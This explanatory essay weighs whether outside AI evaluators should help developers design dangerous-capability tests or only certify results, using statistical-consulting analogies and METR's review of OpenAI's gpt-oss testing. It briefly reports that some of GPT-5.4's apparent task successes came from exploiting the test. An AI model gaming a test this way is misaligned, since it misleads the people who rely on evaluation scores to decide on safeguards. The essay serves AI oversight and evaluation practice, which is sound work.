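# Should third-party AI evaluators help developers design tests or only certify the results?

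## Who tests frontier AI models, and for whom

Third-party evaluation of frontier AI is the testing of the most capable AI models by organisations outside the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies "frontier" to general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the set of frontier models changes as the technology improves. Developers, the companies that build and release these models, test them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a biological weapon. They also bring in third-party evaluators, who run their own tests or check how the developer ran its tests. Customers, governments and the public rely on the evaluators' findings, mostly without being able to check them.

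### A biology test with a risk threshold

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Its staff write 200 questions, each describing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and ask the model to find the fault. The company has promised, in its published safety policy, extra safeguards for any model that answers at least 120 (60 per cent) correctly. That score is a risk threshold, a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back the model.

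The staff ask the model each question once, in plain words, and it answers 104 of them correctly, or 52 per cent. With that score, the company can release the model unchanged.

An outside evaluator then repeats the test with more effort. In the first run the model refused 14 of the questions as too dangerous to answer. The evaluator uses a version without the training that produces refusals, which answers those questions and gets 10 right. Giving the model a search tool and room to keep notes adds another 12 correct answers. The total rises to 126, or 63 per cent, although the model's grasp of virology hasn't changed. At that score, the company has an obligation to the public to put its extra safeguards in place.

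The two scores differ because of elicitation, the work of drawing out the strongest performance a model can give on a test. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the term "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and retries that surround a model during a test. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every report describe the harness along with the score. One of its examples comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models on simulated network attacks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still improving at the highest budget tried. A score like that is a lower bound, as is the 104 in the biology case. The model can answer at least 104 questions, but concluding that it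 cannot reach 120 requires a separate argument that nobody could reasonably have got more out of it.

Scores can also be too high. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may exploit a loophole in the scoring. The evaluator METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the test, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

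If a test of dangerous abilities is inaccurate, a score that is too low suits a developer with a release date better than one that is too high. This is probably the simplest reason to have an outsider do the elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. But the outsider usually knows less than the developer about how to do this. OpenAI now gives evaluators its own guidance on maximum elicitation, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. An evaluator who refused all such help would risk scoring the model too low, so even the most independent evaluator has reason to take some technical advice from the company it is judging.

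### The evaluators and their money

As of late 2026, the third-party evaluators are non-profits, commercial firms and government institutes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, the companies give it what it describes as significant free tokens, and it could hardly run tests at its current scale without them.

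Accenture, a large consulting firm, entered the field in September 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work, and that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better if such a system existed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, added that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, would appear to rule out this sort of tie.

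Smaller firms do much of their business building tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs one such firm called EquiStamp, describes a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity test. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Somebody has to pay for such test items before there is any result to report.

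OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that no payment depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but assessors may still hope that such results will get them invited back.

The government institutes are publicly funded. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems the tests found. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) codes the role of every member institute in three joint international testing exercises. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the published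 record doesn't show its staff running a model; Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, funds and model access it requires. The distinction applies equally to private evaluators such as METR, which can choose what to measure, although a developer can still refuse to allow the measurement.

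Testers who refuse a developer's money still depend on the developer for access to its models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies open their unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Other testers reported having days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, and sharing one connection to the model with rival testers until they all hit its usage limit.

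### The client and the readers

The developer is in practice the client, no matter who pays for the evaluation. It chooses the evaluator, decides which version of the model to hand over and when, and often has a say over what is published. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication. They also class an assessor's own findings from unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after this review.

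Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need the results of tests they do not run. A government agency choosing a model cannot test it for weapons knowledge, and an insurer asked to cover a company that builds on the model has no past losses on which to base a price. Legislators also read or hear about these reports. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how a METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development led some in the field to call for new regulation.

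Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the developers' reasons for not showing these readers the evidence: some of the relevant information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows it to evaluators and has them pass on evidence and reasoned conclusions. The reasoning seems sound as far as it goes. In the biology case, publishing the 200 questions would give them to anyone with bad intentions, and would also spoil the test, since future models would train on them. So the reader gets perhaps one sentence in the system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a model), saying that an outside organisation found the model below the threshold.

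The value of the results then depends on whether readers trust the evaluator, and that trust is already political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long considered AI a possible cause of catastrophe. Readers may suspect an evaluator of wanting a particular answer even if it is independent of every developer.

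### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

Writers use these four words loousely, and sometimes in conflicting senses. OpenAI uses "evaluation" narrowly, to mean a particular test or measurement, such as putting the 200 questions to the model and tallying the answers. An assessment is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, and it may draw on documents and interviews as well as test results.

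An audit starts from a claim or a standard and asks whether the facts match. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. An auditor in the biology case would want the logs as well as the score, to check whether the staff tested the model they released, whether they ran the test four times and reported the lowest count, and whether the written policy contains the figure 120. By this measure, most outside testing so far has fallen short of an audit. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and the contracts behind the deeper engagements were rarely public.

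Assurance is the hardest of the four terms to define. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the word from accounting and distinguish it from audit. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after release, to find what is wrong. Assurance covers both process and outcomes throughout a system's life, and the assessor keeps working with the people who build the system to reduce its risks. For Brundage and colleagues, audits also cover process and continuous monitoring, and assurance is the confidence that an audit gives its readers. They grade this confidence in four levels.

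The disagreement is about substance as well as wording. Kim and colleagues adopt a definition of "assurance" under which the assessor's job includes helping the developer improve. A reader who takes the word to mean "somebody independent has checked this" may not realize that the checker also gave advice.

Certification is a public statement by an evaluator that a result or claim meets a stated standard. It is the shortest of these outputs and carries the most weight, because a reader can act on it without reading anything else. UK AISI considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, though it values them as a check on what companies claim. A narrower certificate is easier to defend, and an evaluator could sign one today, such as "This model scored below 120 on this test, with these tools and this budget." Whether it would reassure readers depends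 on how good the test is.

### May the evaluator help write the test?

In November 2025 OpenAI divided its outside safety work into three forms. In independent evaluations, which are open-ended, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model and draws its own conclusions. For GPT-5 these covered topics such as cyberattacks, deception and planning laboratory work. In a methodology review, outsiders examine how the company runs and interprets its own tests. Their recommendations for gpt-oss, an openly released model, changed the company's procedure. In the third form, expert probing, a panel of specialists tried their own biological scenarios on versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that refuse nothing, and scored how much the guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

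The three forms give outsiders quite different roles. A team running an independent evaluation works independently of the developer's test. A methodology reviewer works within that test and may improve it, while an expert panel contributes judgements that the company uses in its own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, also lists designing bespoke tests for a developer's internal use among the ordinary functions of outside assessors. Few people object to any one of these services, but when one organisation provides several, it is harder to settle whether it may help write a test and later vouch for the result.

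Suppose the evaluator in the biology case keeps to an arm's-length role, judging the model or the developer's claims without having helped to produce the evidence. It first sees the 200 questions when they are finished, or it brings a held-out test, with questions that the developer has never seen and cannot tune a model to. It does its own elicitation, scores the model at 126 and reports that it is over the threshold. It may also notice that a third of the developer's questions ask for facts found in any textbook, so the score is weak evidence of whether a novice could grow anything. By then the threshold is already in a published policy and the release is a week away, so the evaluator can withhold its certificate or add a caveat, but it cannot fix the test in time.

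An evaluator in an advisory role arrives three months earlier. It recommends replacing the textbook questions with problems that require hands-on lab experience, letting the model use tools, and basing the threshold on working virologists' scores. The developer decides which changes to adopt and makes them, which improves the test. But the evaluator doesn't certify anything, so the public has to rely on the developer's word for the result.

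The third possibility is that one organisation advises on the test's design and later certifies the result. No other outsider knows the test so well, and nobody has to spend weeks bringing a second evaluator up to date. But suppose a model scores 118, two points below the threshold for more safeguards, and the evaluator then finds that the answer key looks doubtful for six questions it proposed itself. Correcting the key would add three points and put the model over the threshold. The evaluator would have to tell its client, just before release, that the model needs more safeguards and that the evaluator's own mistake had hidden this. An evaluator that had not worked on the test would have to report only the need for safeguards.

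## Cross-sectional, longitudinal and interactive consulting in statistics

Statisticians who advise on studies that other people run and publish were debating how far to get involved, and who is responsible for the result, long before anyone tested an AI model. Most of what they wrote is practical advice based on decades of experience, with hardly any experiments behind it. It provides terms for how long a consultant stays on a project and how closely the consultant and researchers work together, although statisticians often conflate these two things.

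### How long the consultant stays

The words "cross-sectional" and "longitudinal" come from study design. A cross-sectional study measures a group of people once, while a longitudinal study follows the same people for months or years. Similarly, cross-sectional consulting is advice at one point in a project, and longitudinal consulting continues throughout the project. The standard reference for the distinction is *Statistical Rules of Thumb* (van Belle, 2008), a handbook whose rules for consultants include "Make Distinctions" and "Agree on Assignment of Responsibilities".

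In a cross-sectional consultation, for example, a doctor asks a statistician how many patients a trial needs, gets a number and never comes back. In a longitudinal one, the same statistician would also plan how to assign patients to treatments, learn of any dropouts, run the analysis and check the wording of the paper. Much work falls between the two. In *Exploring the potential of large language models for integration into an academic statistical consulting service* (2024), statisticians at the University of Freiburg, who handle more than 250 requests for advice a year, distinguish individual consultations, cooperation on a particular project and long-term collaboration.

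A single consultation can come at any stage of a study. In *Statistical consulting guidelines for new researchers in psychiatry and mental health*, Lovik and Dusseldorp (2024) urge clients to book their first appointment before collecting any data, but report that most first appointments come during the analysis. Short consultations therefore tend to be late too, and people can easily blame the short format for problems caused by the late start.

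### How closely the two sides work

A consultant can attend meetings for a year without learning much about the study. Moses and Louis (1984) give the clearest account of closer work in *Statistical Consulting in Clinical Research*. They begin by objecting to the caller who promises that a simple problem will take only a minute, because this treats the statistician like an equipment installer. They call collaboration a "two-way street". The statistician learns what the doctor wants to find out and explains it back until the doctor agrees that the explanation is right. The doctor does the same with the statistics. Each reads some of the other's field, and neither leaves out an awkward detail to spare the other trouble. The statistician may also watch the measuring equipment in use. Their account concerns joint work lasting at least several weeks and excludes questions that really do take five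 minutes.

In their smallest example, a researcher records a phase angle (a position in a repeating cycle) of 10° on one day and 350° on the next. A statistician who sees only the two numbers averages them and gets 180°. But on a circle the readings are 20° apart, on either side of 0°, so the typical angle is 0° and the statistician's answer is off by 180°, the largest possible error.

Christensen (2019), in *Principles for Statistical Consulting*, retells a subtler case from a 1957 paper by the statistician A. W. Kimball. A geneticist wanted to compare how many mutations gamma rays and neutrons cause. Gamma rays made up about 7 per cent of the radiation from his neutron source, so he cut the neutron mutation counts by 7 per cent. The statistician accepted the corrected counts, fitted a straight line to each set and compared the slopes. But the correction is right only if gamma rays and neutrons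 cause equally many mutations per dose, which is what the geneticist was trying to find out. Suppose neutrons cause five times as many. Out of 100 units of radiation, the 7 units of gamma rays would produce 7 mutations and the 93 units of neutrons would produce 465, so the right deduction is about 1.5 per cent.

Kimball called this an error of the third kind, which means giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Cox (1999) considered it the most common error in statistical work. To prevent it in the geneticist's case, someone had to ask where the 93 per cent came from rather than find a better formula.

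The American Statistical Association's guide for clients (2003) contrasts a full collaborator with a technical advisor who stays "somewhat more distant" from the project. The collaborator meets the researchers regularly, and they teach each other. The advisor answers questions as they come up, which takes less of everybody's time and suits a researcher who can design and analyse a study and needs help only with specific choices. However, the advisor mostly hears about problems the researcher has already noticed, and so could miss one like the geneticist's, which he had not noticed.

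At the other extreme, Hyams (1971) described the statistician's fantasy of an "Ideal Consultation", which is a "working-together" in search of a truth rather than a consultation. In it, the biologist has taken courses in statistics, and the statistician has learned the names of the biologist's animals.

### Two dimensions

Christensen's lecture slides list two types of consulting. "Cross-Sectional (Advisory)" consulting is a brief and rather superficial conversation about existing data or analyses, and "Longitudinal (Interactive)" consulting is a long, often collegial relationship. Cox likewise advised statisticians to collaborate, meaning work with an investigator over time, rather than consult, meaning talk occasionally about specific points. None of the writers cited here lists cross-sectional, longitudinal and interactive consulting as three separate types, though Christensen comes closest.

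Both put brief, distant work at one end of a single scale and long, close work at the other. As a description of what usually happens this is probably right, since two people from different fields need time to understand each other. But duration and closeness can come apart. According to the American Statistical Association, a researcher may need an advisor only once, or may consult one at every stage from design to reporting. An advisor who answers questions at every stage is there for the whole project and still keeps a distance. That makes two dimensions and four combinations:

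| | Distant exchange (advisory) | Close exchange (interactive) |
|---|---|---|
| **One point in the project (cross-sectional)** | A researcher asks whether to use a t test or a Mann-Whitney U test, gets an answer and leaves. | A statistician asks a client about her four groups of patients, and she rewrites her hypotheses. |
| **Start to end (longitudinal)** | A statistician answers written questions at every stage of a two-year trial, which the researcher designs and analyses alone. | A statistician and a team of rheumatologists develop a new method and publish together. |

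The t test and the Mann-Whitney U test are standard ways to compare two groups. A competent statistician can choose between them in five minutes if the researcher has described the data correctly.

The client with four groups comes from the practice of Dusseldorp, who changed the topic to protect her. Her patients had received a drug, a psychological treatment, both or neither. She predicted that every treated group would be less anxious than the untreated one, and that the group given both treatments would be the least anxious. She wanted to know how to test this. Dusseldorp asked what each group had received and recognised a factorial design, which varies two treatments independently so that one study can test both. Dusseldorp then asked whether she wanted to know if the drug worked, if the psychological treatment worked, and if the effect of one depended on the other. The client said she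 did. A few questions had changed what the study was about, so close exchange doesn't always need a long engagement.

The rheumatologists wanted to add patients' own reports to the standard measure of arthritis activity. This required factor analysis, a technique that condenses many variables into a few, but no existing form of it could handle both missing data and repeated measurements of the same patients. As Lovik and Dusseldorp tell it, an ad hoc session turned into a long-term collaboration that produced the method, a clinical paper and a methodological one, moving the statistician to the opposite corner of the grid without anyone having planned it.

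The advisor to the two-year trial is an invented example, though independent statisticians in drug trials can keep a similar distance for years. Such an advisor knows the project's history and may notice that the main outcome in the final report differs from the one in the plan, but only if the researcher asks and sends both documents. For the same reason, a "longitudinal" contract between an AI developer and an evaluator could mean that the evaluator helps write every question, or that it receives a score once a month.

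### Five roles that clients expect

*Statistical Consulting in a University* (Kirk, 1991) draws on more than thirty years of consulting to describe the five roles clients most often expect a statistician to play: helper, leader, data-blesser, collaborator and teacher.

A helper is a technician who supplies a fact or runs the analysis the client asks for. Kirk thinks this role is often appropriate but unsatisfying, because the helper seldom finds out what became of the advice. It can also lead to bad analyses, since some clients ask the wrong question or leave out something important about the data.

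When the statistician acts as leader, the client sits back and expects the statistician to make sense of the data. "With so much data, surely there must be something here," one client told Kirk. Often there isn't, because nobody had a clear question in mind when collecting it. The leader may also be working in a science that he or she barely knows. One of Kirk's colleagues spent several months designing and analysing an experiment for a very passive client, and the results cast doubt on a widely held theory. The client, a well-known psychologist, credited her in a footnote. After she pointed to the American Psychological Association's principle that major contributors become joint authors, he agreed to make her one. Despite her deep involvement, the work was hardly interactive, because interactive consulting requires the client to take part too.

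Kirk finds the collaborator's role the most satisfying. The client and statistician pool their knowledge, ideally from the first idea to the final report, and this improves the research. The statistician's reward includes joint authorship, which would also make him or her a poor choice to referee the paper.

Kirk sees teaching as part of all good consulting. The consultant learns about another science, and the client learns to ask, before an experiment starts, how many subjects it needs and what else might explain the result. The client then designs the next study better.

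### The data-blesser

According to Kirk, no statistician likes the remaining role, but most cannot avoid it. In his typical case, a client turns up just before lunch with the final draft of a paper and asks whether Tables 3 and 4 look okay. The statistician makes several suggestions and hurries off to what remains of the lunch hour. A year later a reprint of the paper arrives, with a footnote thanking the statistician for contributing to the statistical analysis. Reading on, the statistician discovers that the client ran 50 t tests and reported 3 of them as significant at the .05 level.

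A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if luck alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. In 50 tests, luck alone should therefore produce two or three significant results on average. If none of the 50 effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance of getting three or more is about 46 per cent. So the paper's three findings are roughly what one would expect if none of the effects were real.

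Everyone involved may have been honest. Tables 3 and 4 may have been good, and the statistician did make suggestions about them. But a reader of the footnote would assume that a statistician had approved the analysis, when the statistician had looked at only two tables and didn't know how many tests had been run for the paper.

Kirk recommends a strongly worded policy that clients must get written approval for every credit line, but admits that this will not eliminate the problem. Moses and Louis also want the statistician to review any acknowledgement, because it assigns responsibility as well as credit, and Cox advises asking "firmly" to see the wording before the paper is submitted. These precautions would help only so far, because a statistician who asked to see only the footnote might well have approved it. To protect the reader, the statistician would have to see the whole paper, or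 the footnote would have to state that the statistician saw only the two tables. An AI developer can thank an outside organisation just as briefly in a system card and leave out just as much.

The client before lunch may not have realised what the footnote would suggest, but the "Rubber Stamper" in Van Belle's (1995) *Some Extremes in Client Types, Their Characteristics and the Expected Roles* knows exactly. This client, one of fifteen kinds in a half-joking table, just wants somebody to certify a p-value (the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by luck) below 0.05, and preferably below 0.01, and expects the consultant to be a "Witch Doctor". Another, the "Kitchen Statistician", wants a statistician to approve an analysis that a referee has already criticised severely. Only the last of the fifteen, the "Scientist", treats the statistician as a coworker. The list doesn't show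 how common such clients are, but the joke, which apparently dates from 1982, works only if statisticians recognise the person who wants the certificate and doesn't care about the analysis.

### Advice after the experiment

By the time the statistician saw Tables 3 and 4, it was too late to change the experiment. Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern experimental design, gave the best-known warning about this in his 1938 presidential address to the First Indian Statistical Congress. He said that to consult a statistician once an experiment is over is "often merely to ask him to conduct a post mortem examination", which can perhaps show why the experiment failed.

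Lovik and Dusseldorp list several experiments from their own practice with design flaws that later analysis could not fix. One study gave every participant three treatments in the same order, so nobody could separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of its place in the sequence. A randomised trial had only 15 people in each group, too few to show whether a patient characteristic made a moderate difference to how well the treatment worked. Moses and Louis quote their colleague Helena Kraemer on what a statistician should tell such clients, "We cannot do magic, and we can't participate in cover-ups."

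Early advice can improve a study as well as prevent failures. Moses and Louis give the example of a Canadian trial that compared a drug called sulfinpyrazone with a placebo in patients at risk of a stroke. A factorial design, which Dusseldorp's client had also used without knowing it, let the researchers test aspirin as well at little extra cost. Aspirin proved to be the better treatment, and a statistician consulted only after the trial could not have added it.

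Fisher qualified his remark with "often" and "perhaps", but *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* (2025) quotes it and concludes that no analytical method can rescue a study with a poor design. The American Statistical Association tells clients that a statistician who arrives after data collection can still choose suitable methods, look for missing data and other threats, and check that the conclusions fit the results. If the data cannot answer the original question, the statistician may be able to point out what they can answer. Dusseldorp's client already had her data when she asked for help, and her design was sound, but she had been asking the wrong questions of the data.

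One good meeting before the experiment would meet Fisher's objection. He did not say that a statistician should stay for the whole project, or whether the one who helped plan an experiment should also judge it. The second question is the harder one for an AI evaluator. His post-mortem metaphor might even favour a separate judge. A post-mortem comes too late for the patient but can be very useful to other people, who would probably prefer that someone other than the patient's own doctor carried it out.

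### Where the analogy with AI evaluators stops

Most of this advice assumes a client who wants a sound answer for its own use. A doctor who runs a trial badly wastes years of work and may prescribe the wrong drug, so the doctor has reason to listen when a statistician finds a flaw. An AI developer also needs to know what its model can do, but a low score helps it release on time, and people outside the company bear much of the harm if the score is too low. Even a sincere developer therefore faces some of the pressure that produces a Rubber Stamper.

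Statisticians' results also reach outsiders, and the American Statistical Association lists regulators, journals and the media among the audiences for a finished study. A journal's referees can read the methods and another laboratory can repeat the experiment, but readers of the system card in the biology case can do neither.

Statisticians rely largely on a consultant's character to keep the consultant honest. Christensen summarises a list of duties that the statistician W. Edwards Deming drew up in 1965, in which the same consultant explains the merits of different plans for collecting data and later reports on how reliable the results are. Deming's safeguard was that statisticians, when asked which result they would like to see, should be able to answer that they "couldn't care less". A client who has worked with the consultant for months can judge whether that is true, but a stranger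 reading the report can't.

Withdrawing from a bad project, as statisticians usually do, doesn't help outsiders either. Christensen advises consultants to withdraw gracefully and quickly when a client insists on faulty methods, and Cox would retreat from a misguided investigation as soon as politeness allowed. The American Statistical Association holds that an ethical statistician insists on full disclosure of methods and results in any publication, but it also gives clients the right to require confidentiality. A consultant who has left also has little say over what the client publishes. This may be good enough when only the consultant and client are involved, since the client loses the help and knows why. If an AI evaluator withdrew politely and kept the reason confidential, the people relying on its work would not find out that anything was wrong.

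## Helping a developer design its tests

An evaluator that first sees the biology test a week before release can report its flaws, but one that saw the plan three months earlier could have got the developer to fix them. The case for letting evaluators help design tests rests on four premises: nobody can salvage a badly designed test afterwards, outsiders know things about test design that developers miss, some tests can be run only within the developer's organization, and developers act on advice. Each is partly true. The best evidence on whether developers act on advice is a review METR did for OpenAI in 2025.

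### Repairing a test after the fact

Fisher's remark about post-mortems applies best to experiments that are expensive to repeat, but an AI model can take the same test again the next day. If six answers in the biology test's key are wrong, the staff can correct them and rescore the model's stored answers in an hour. METR likewise corrected its estimate for GPT-5.4 after the run.

A flawed test is much harder to repair when people take part in it. METR once found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20 per cent slower, and in August 2025 it began a larger experiment with newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that feedback and surveys from participants showed the new data to be unreliable. METR changed the design rather than try to correct the numbers. METR designs tests professionally, so even an experienced adviser may not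 prevent this kind of failure.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research, which cited a survey of Anthropic staff as evidence. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way the survey framed them. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". That mistake was easy to correct, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allows for changes METR expected Anthropic to make, does not criticize how the company presents its evidence. But correcting the count doesn't add respondents or change the questions. Someone who had read a draft of the questionnaire could have raised those problems before staff filled it in.

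A test also has to be repaired before the decision that depends on it. This matters most for an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, because the developer cannot take it back. If the staff find the wrong answers in the key a week after such a release, rerunning the test is easy but won't protect anyone.

Tests may go wrong more often in implementation than in design, though. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI scored 24 AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) against 46 criteria, and most benchmarks did best on design and worst on implementation. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a methodology review is most valuable early, while the design can still change, but it cannot catch errors that emerge only during testing. An adviser might approve 200 excellent virology questions and never learn that the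 scoring program marks right answers wrong when they end in a full stop. Early advice is therefore most useful for studies with human participants and for irreversible releases, and less useful for question sets that a computer can rerun.

### What outsiders know

METR's criticism of the survey drew on its own earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get answers to similar questions that are calibrated, meaning that people's confidence matches how often they are right. Anthropic's staff could have read that research, but METR had learned about the problem by running such surveys.

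Knowledge of the subject being tested is also useful. OpenAI wrote its long biological-risk questions and their marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, a firm that had worked with dangerous agents in national security settings. The Frontier Model Forum gives examples of flaws a specialist might notice in a draft test. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only general microbiology. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network. A test can also be so hard that a dangerous model would fail it.

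Outsiders can also compare companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses a common reporting standard to check what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed about their chemical and biological tests in published reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator with access to several companies' unpublished methods would have more to compare. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an evaluator could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. A developer may therefore withhold the details on which it most needs advice.

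An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still lack the skills to run a test safely. OpenAI has described third-party cybersecurity evaluations in which a misconfigured testing environment let models reach the public internet. A virologist who writes excellent questions may not know how to isolate a computer, but the developer's security staff probably do.

### Tests that need the developer's machines

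For gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running their own tests. The work involved fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise, so independent tests would probably not have reached the worst case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing and used OpenAI's own most effective training methods. An evaluator funded by donations could hardly have matched that budget or those methods.

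Still, several obstacles keep some methods inside the developer, and the developer could remove some of them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its replies. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and white-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. Evaluators can use some of the deeper methods through an interface that the developer controls, without holding a copy of the model. Two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas with more than 20 business days, an evaluator can write tests for a particular model, debug them and rerun them.

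When evaluators get deeper access, someone at the company has to supervise them. An evaluator that can fine-tune a model and inspect its safeguards also learns things that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file. They concede that some of the newer tools for protecting secrets are still too inefficient for very large computations.

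So even if a test has to run on the developer's machines, the developer's staff may not have to run it. When they do, an outside evaluator could still advise on the plan beforehand, watch the run or check the logs afterwards. Needing the developer's machines is a reason to give the evaluator access to them, but not in itself a reason to have it help design the test.

### The gpt-oss review

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuning could push the model to "High" capability, the risk threshold in its published safety policy. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI staff trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them.

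Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and a researcher, Daniel Kang. METR says it received an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. It also had a one-hour question session with Wallace's team. OpenAI then took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments.

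OpenAI also required each recommendation to improve elicitation or add an evaluation, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data the company could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines also invited ideas for safeguards, and METR sent one. The scope excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on.

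METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six for further evaluations, one for a safeguard and three requests for information. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3, a model METR describes as close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the fourth. METR reasoned that a model's whole classification might turn on that one test. It marked six of the recommendations as urgent, and later compared them with the published paper:

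| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did, by METR's account |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores and reran every model |
| Fine-tune on material more like ProtocolQA | Added such material to the training |
| Show how scores rise with more computing effort during the test | Published this for one evaluation |
| State the money, skill and data an attacker is assumed to have | Defined them in the paper |
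| Separate refusals from real failures | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for High capability and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

### Nine recommendations or eight

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight: five on elicitation, two further evaluations and one request for information. The ninth is probably the request for criteria, in the last row above. METR classed it as "partially addressed" and left it out of its total, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists it as implemented.

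However, the model card has no separate count for METR. It reports that OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent, and METR may have taken its figure of nine from there. The totals don't show whether it did. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves five for the other two reviewers, but subtracting METR's six urgent ones from the 12 leaves six urgent ones. Either some recommendations came from more than one reviewer, or METR and OpenAI counted differently.

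### The thresholds OpenAI did not share

The item in dispute matters more than the count, because a score means little without a baseline to compare it with. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn in a laboratory. Every model in the comparison beat 63 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80 per cent, the score for the experts' most common answers. On another test, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert as its indicative threshold, and every model fell short. If it had used the same threshold for tacit knowledge, every model would have exceeded it. Baseline labels can also differ between sources, as with ProtocolQA, where the model card calls 54 per cent the experts' "consensus" baseline and Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile.

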